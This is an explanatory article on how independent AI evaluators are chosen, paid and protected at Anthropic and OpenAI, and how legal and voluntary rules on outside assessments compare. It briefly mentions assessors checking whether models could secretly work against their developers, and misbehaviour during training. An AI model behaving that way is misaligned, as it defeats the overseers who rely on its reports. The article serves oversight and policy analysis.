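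Anthropic also uses SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture. Both have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. Accenture is a surprising choice because in December 2025 it announced a partnership with Anthropic to help businesses adopt Claude, with training for about 30,000 Accenture staff. A critical report could put that business at risk, so Accenture's evaluators would need strong protection from pressure by the rest of the firm.

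METR's autumn assessment gives some idea of how much a right to redact matters. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR could also publish its main estimate, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It said a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it.

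METR still published conclusions that Anthropic might have disliked, including its view that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold, but the redactions kept readers from checking the reasoning. In the earlier example, a false report had a 35% chance of discovery, mostly through back-checks and outside researchers. If redactions ruled out both, the chance would fall to about 11%, and an evaluator with $10 million to lose would accept about $1.1 million to hide a flaw, instead of $3.5 million. An overseer could avoid this by having its own staff read the unredacted report and repeat some of the analysis.

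The amounts at stake may also be far larger than in the example. METR published its assessment two weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public. If investors value a company at $1 trillion, a finding that lowers its value by 0.01% costs the owners $100 million.

### A dispute over publication

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon promised "editorial independence". But two people told Reuters that both companies privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 2026). The companies worried that embedded staff could carry trade secrets to rivals.

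That worry is reasonable. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models in one, and probed METR's publicly accessible systems in the other. METR believes no sensitive information was reached, but an embedded team would hold much more valuable secrets than a team that tests public models.

One of Reuters' sources described two precautions under discussion, both of which would have drawbacks. The first was to have the developer's employees watch embedded evaluators work. Staff would then probably be less willing to tell an evaluator about a problem their managers wanted to hide. The second was to stop an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would make each evaluator more dependent on a single developer and leave other developers with fewer evaluators to choose from. METR had agreements with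 both Anthropic and OpenAI by November, so the companies evidently did not apply the second precaution to whole organisations.

Another source told Reuters that information a developer considers a trade secret is often the same information an evaluator needs to judge the risk. For example, knowing how much computing power a training run used could help a competitor, but it could also help an evaluator see how quickly a model's abilities are growing. A developer could therefore remove important evidence even under a rule that allows redactions only for trade secrets. Someone other than the developer would have to decide which claims of secrecy are justified.

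### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Published terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
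| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its priorities within that run; a second assessment, of monitoring, has preliminary agreement |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, unpaid, with a public report |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

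OpenAI's four assessors mostly examine different things, so often only one of them will be able to make a particular finding. Having four therefore does not make OpenAI's evaluations four times as hard to corrupt. Apollo and METR could check each other to some extent, since both look for misbehaviour during training.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce's staff can examine a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' raw reasoning. They can also see selected tests, many records of earlier runs, and documents that lay out the case for a model's safety. OpenAI must approve each staff member and decides whether to grant requests for further access.

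Transluce plans to publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. This discourages OpenAI from refusing requests, because readers will know about the refusals. It does less to prevent OpenAI from choosing a convenient set of tests at the start, since Transluce may not know what other tests exist.

Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A serious flaw in such a model could stay out of the public report even if nobody took a bribe. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full report, and Transluce can take unresolved disagreements directly to the committee. This is a real safeguard against managers who want to suppress a finding, but the foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, so its interests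 are not the same as the public's.

Transluce and OpenAI also plan a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so Transluce will be writing its first report around the time OpenAI decides how much access to offer for the second assessment. Fixing the terms of the second assessment before the pilot started would have removed the pressure this puts on Transluce.

Apollo's terms protect it more clearly against censorship of unfavourable findings. According to Apollo's summary, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain publicly how its conditions limited its work. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls this right "meta-transparency" and treats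 it as essential to the pilot. Under OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts, even the agreement's terms were confidential.

Apollo's rules on conversations with employees are weaker. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so. But OpenAI can infer from each request that an employee may have talked, and employees who expect this may keep quiet. Chassang and Padró i Miquel's work on whistleblowers suggests that Apollo could partly remedy this by regularly requesting confirmation on subjects that no employee has raised.

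Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Those messages would be valuable because employees wrote them without an evaluator in mind. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

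Goodfire's role looks least like an independent evaluation. Mowshowitz compares it to contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire's owners value its independence. Still, the prospect of another offer would be an unusually large incentive to please OpenAI, and a ban on evaluators that a developer already owns would not remove that incentive.

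OpenAI's protocols also include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. The effect of a cooling-off period depends on its length. In the earlier example, an adverse report cost a researcher $180,000 in expected future pay from a developer, while a $120,000 bribe was enough to make the researcher bury a finding. A two-year wait before taking the job would reduce the expected loss to about $149,000 at a 10% discount rate, and the wait would have to exceed four years to bring the loss below $120,000. Shorter periods could work better than this calculation suggests, though, because a developer may be less likely to hire someone after a long wait.

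### What did companies promise the White House?

On September 29, 2026, six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The signatories agreed to have outside auditors or evaluators assess whether their controls work. Internal teams would then deal with the risks they identified, supervised by an independent board committee.

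In *Schellman CEO*, Avani Desai (2026), who heads the audit firm Schellman, welcomes the accord but argues that it leaves a large gap because it does not define who is qualified to carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire the same firm that designed its controls, agree on a narrow scope and receive a favourable report. Desai proposes minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships before work begins, and independent review of assessors' work. Schellman sells accredited assessments and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the gap she describes still exists.

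Desai predicted that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality, and OpenAI and Anthropic soon provided an example. Both linked their new programmes to the accord, but Transluce's team at OpenAI lacks the employee-like access that METR's team has at Anthropic.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction to companies to police themselves. The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. If the accord became binding without defining independence, every developer would have to buy an assessment but could still look for a lenient assessor. Compulsory assessments could then increase demand for leniency, as compulsory audits did in Gujarat before the experiment there.

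The US government also examines some models. An executive order of June 2, 2026, set up a voluntary framework that gives the government early access to advanced models. In September, the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged President Trump to publish the framework and objected to the confidential process. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release the framework.

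Government tests could serve as back-checks on private evaluators. But a back-check deters a false report only if the evaluator knows it might happen, and a secret framework gives evaluators little reason to expect one. The government could publish the share of evaluations it repeats without revealing its methods.

### What does the law require?

European law goes further than the accord. The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models and imposes extra duties for the most capable ones. A code of practice from July 2025 describes one way to comply. Developers that sign the code agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models. They can skip this if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search for a qualified evaluator and fail to find one. The second exception could matter a great deal because only a few hundred people worldwide do this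 work.

Under the code, the developer still chooses the evaluator. But since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, and to fine a developer that refuses access. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $50 billion in turnover, that would be $1.5 billion, or 15 times the stake in the example. The Commission's powers come closest to the economic models, in which the overseer hires the supervisor, though they are meant for particular concerns and not for routine testing of every model.

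California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks and describe outside evaluators' involvement when they release a new model, but they do not have to use outside evaluators. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, 1% of the stake in the example. The act also protects certain employees who report serious dangers, but an evaluator on another organisation's payroll would probably not qualify.

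Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. A June 2026 discussion draft in the U.S. House, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), includes a subtitle on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protections. Combining verification with whistleblower protections makes sense because insiders are often best able to expose a corrupt verifier. The effect of any such law will depend mostly on who chooses and pays the verifiers.

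The table below compares the main arrangements. "Unclear" means missing information, which may conceal either a good rule or a bad one.

| | Anthropic's evaluators | OpenAI's assessors | White House accord | EU rules | California law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses? | Anthropic | OpenAI | The developer | The developer; the Commission can also appoint experts | The developer, if it uses any |
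| Who pays? | METR unpaid; others unclear | Transluce unpaid; others unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Not specified |
| How many? | At least three | Four, mostly on separate tasks | Unclear | No fixed number | None required |
| How long do they stay? | Unclear | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo | Unclear | No fixed term | No fixed term |
| Does anyone re-check? | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | The Commission can | No requirement |
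| Who controls publication? | METR, subject to redactions | Transluce and Apollo, subject to redactions | Unclear | The developer reports results to the Commission | The developer describes evaluators' role |
| Penalties | Unclear | Unclear | None, as it is voluntary | Up to 3% of the developer's turnover or €15 million | Up to $1 million per violation by the developer |
| Licensing of evaluators | Anthropic's own criteria | OpenAI's own approval | No qualifications defined | Evaluators must be qualified, but need no licence | None |

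The fines in the last two columns fall on developers that break the rules. They would affect an evaluator that lied, but only indirectly, by making developers less willing to deal with it.

### A standard written by evaluators

Evaluators have also tried to set their own terms. The AI Evaluator Forum's standard AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, ends with a checklist in which evaluators describe the conditions they worked under. Two of the conditions are that the developer did not control the evaluator organisationally or financially, and that the evaluator clearly disclosed relevant conflicts of interest. METR, Transluce and SecureBio were early adopters, and Transluce will use AEF-1 to document its OpenAI pilot.

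A checklist like this makes a private agreement easier to judge. An overseer can see that one evaluator had to accept redactions and another did not, and give their reports different weight. But disclosure does not by itself increase what a developer must offer an evaluator to collude. The developer can still offer future work to an evaluator that has disclosed that it hopes for some.

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of September 2026 asks developers to go further and bring in evaluators that no developer owns or governs and that have no other significant business with developers. It also asks that evaluators be able to speak directly to the company's board, and that redactions be temporary and limited to purposes such as security, privacy and intellectual property. Its signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

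Two of the letter's conditions concern evaluators' future access and funding. Under them, developers should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators should have reliable funding even after reaching such conclusions. The signatories also ask for the same access as a highly privileged employee, including candid one-on-one conversations with staff. By the letter's conditions, Transluce's pilot does well on direct contact with the board but falls short on access. Accenture would probably struggle to meet the condition about other business.

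The letter leaves the choice of evaluator to the developer, so a developer could meet every condition in it and still pick the most sympathetic evaluator available. The conditions also don't include random assignment, limited terms, back-checks or penalties for false reports. The signatories say that their list is not comprehensive, and most of the missing measures would need an overseer with legal powers, which a letter to companies cannot create.

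### How much does AEF-1 miss?

When Bak-Coleman criticised the Forum's ties to the AI industry in November 2026, people involved in the project responded by pointing to AEF-1. Bak-Coleman then examined the standard and found five gaps:

- The question about employment covers only people who work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation.
- Evaluators have to disclose a competitor's ownership stake, but nothing expressly forbids a competitor from controlling them.
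- The rules on family, friends and colleagues are too narrow.
- The standard cannot deal with an evaluator's hope of future access.
- Donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

The first gap is the best documented. Besides the METR evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic, Bak-Coleman describes two cases involving OpenAI. One researcher had consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion, and OpenAI lists them as a contributor to its report on GPT-4o. They later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o. Another researcher left OpenAI for METR and then worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention the researcher's earlier job.

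None of these cases is evidence that anyone softened a finding. Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is the disclosure section of METR's own assessment, so METR seems to have revealed more than the checklist asked for. The sources for the other two cases include the researchers' own websites. The complaint is that readers should not have to search for such ties. This would be easy to fix. The journal *PNAS*, for instance, treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

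Disclosing past jobs at AI companies is easy, but excluding everyone who has held one would be difficult in such a small field. Bak-Coleman cites a compromise used by two American heart associations, which let guideline panel members with ties to an affected company join the discussion but not vote on the relevant recommendations. An AI evaluator could similarly let a former OpenAI employee help design the tests, where inside knowledge is most useful, and leave the verdict to colleagues without such ties.

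The second gap is that a developer that controls an evaluator could use it to damage a rival, or two rivals could trade favours if each controls an evaluator that assesses the other. Bak-Coleman's example is Anthropic's investment in Goodfire. If Anthropic still holds that stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not stop Goodfire from evaluating Anthropic's rivals. A small shareholding does not amount to control, so this example shows a possible loophole more than an abuse.

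Bak-Coleman is right that no checklist can remove the hope of future access. Every evaluator without a guaranteed place has that hope, so a question about it would get the same answer from all of them. The gap over donors is also hard to close. Evaluators could ask their donors about investments in AI companies, but a small evaluator may be unable to verify the answers or afford to turn the money down.

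### The ban on payment for findings

One of the letter's conditions, that evaluators refuse any payment or reward that depends on what they conclude, conflicts with the economic models. The condition rules out paying an evaluator for a clean report, which is an obvious form of bribery. Read literally, it also rules out a government reward for proving that a model has a serious flaw. In the standard economic model, such rewards are the most efficient way to raise the bribe an evaluator would demand.

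Suppose an evaluator has $71 million in donations, the amount METR recently raised, and would lose it all if somebody exposed a false report. If the probability of detection were 0.2 and the evaluator had no moral objections, the smallest bribe it would accept would be about $14 million. This estimate is probably too high, because much of the money pays for work that the evaluator would no longer have to do. To resist a $100 million bribe, it would need another $86 million in rewards for reporting the flaw, and the letter's terms would bar it from accepting them.

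The signatories were writing to companies and may have been thinking only of companies' payments. An exception for rewards from the overseer would remove the conflict. The exception should not cover rewards that developers pay for bad news about their own models, because a developer could set the reward too low, dispute the evidence or stop paying when a finding became expensive.

Rewards still warrant caution where evidence is soft. A bonus for accuracy would fit the letter's wording better, since it would depend on whether a report proves correct, not on its conclusion. But it would need back-checks, which the letter does not call for.

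### How much assurance would a better audit give?

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues (January 2026), defines four levels of assurance, which offer a different way to compare arrangements. It recommends the first level, at which auditors mostly trust the developer's information, as a baseline for frontier AI. It recommends the second, at which auditors have much deeper access to internal information, as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

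METR's 11 weeks of interviews and internal data at Anthropic look closer to the second level than the first. Transluce's pilot is harder to place because it includes raw reasoning and internal tests, but only those OpenAI selects. Neither arrangement could rule out a determined effort by the developer to hide something.

The levels mainly describe how confident an auditor can be about what the developer has told it. An overseer also needs to know whether the auditor will report what it finds, which a higher level does not guarantee. A team that spends longer inside a developer has more chances to uncover deception, but also more to lose if the developer ends the relationship. An overseer that required the second level without protecting evaluators' access and finances could get better-informed evaluators with stronger reasons to keep quiet.

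When Anthropic announced METR's access, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reported. Repeatable tests are especially useful against collusion because a second team can rerun them and catch a false result without trusting the first team.

### Which points of influence remain open?

Direct payment is probably the smallest remaining problem at Anthropic and OpenAI, at least for METR's autumn assessment and Transluce's pilot, because neither METR nor Transluce took a fee. An overseer would still need to know what the other evaluators earn and whether they sell the developer anything else.

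Control over publication has improved but remains a weakness. An evaluator that can announce a redaction gives the overseer a reason to ask questions, but the overseer may learn nothing more without the power to see the missing evidence. Transluce's reports to the OpenAI Foundation's committee and the Commission's power to demand access to models are two ways around a public redaction.

The clearest weakness is that the companies choose their own evaluators. Both picked respected organisations, several of which have criticised AI developers, so they do not appear to have been seeking leniency this time. Their freedom to choose would matter more after an evaluator had delayed a profitable release. The developer could then switch to a more lenient evaluator and claim it needed different expertise, and an overseer would struggle to disprove this.

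The undisclosed terms could either strengthen or weaken resistance to collusion. A contract might contain strict penalties for dishonesty, or a clause that lets the developer end the work at any time. A fixed term could protect METR's team from early dismissal, while an open-ended one could leave it dependent on Anthropic's goodwill. Developers could answer these questions without revealing trade secrets by publishing how long each evaluator's access lasts, who can end it early and for what reasons.
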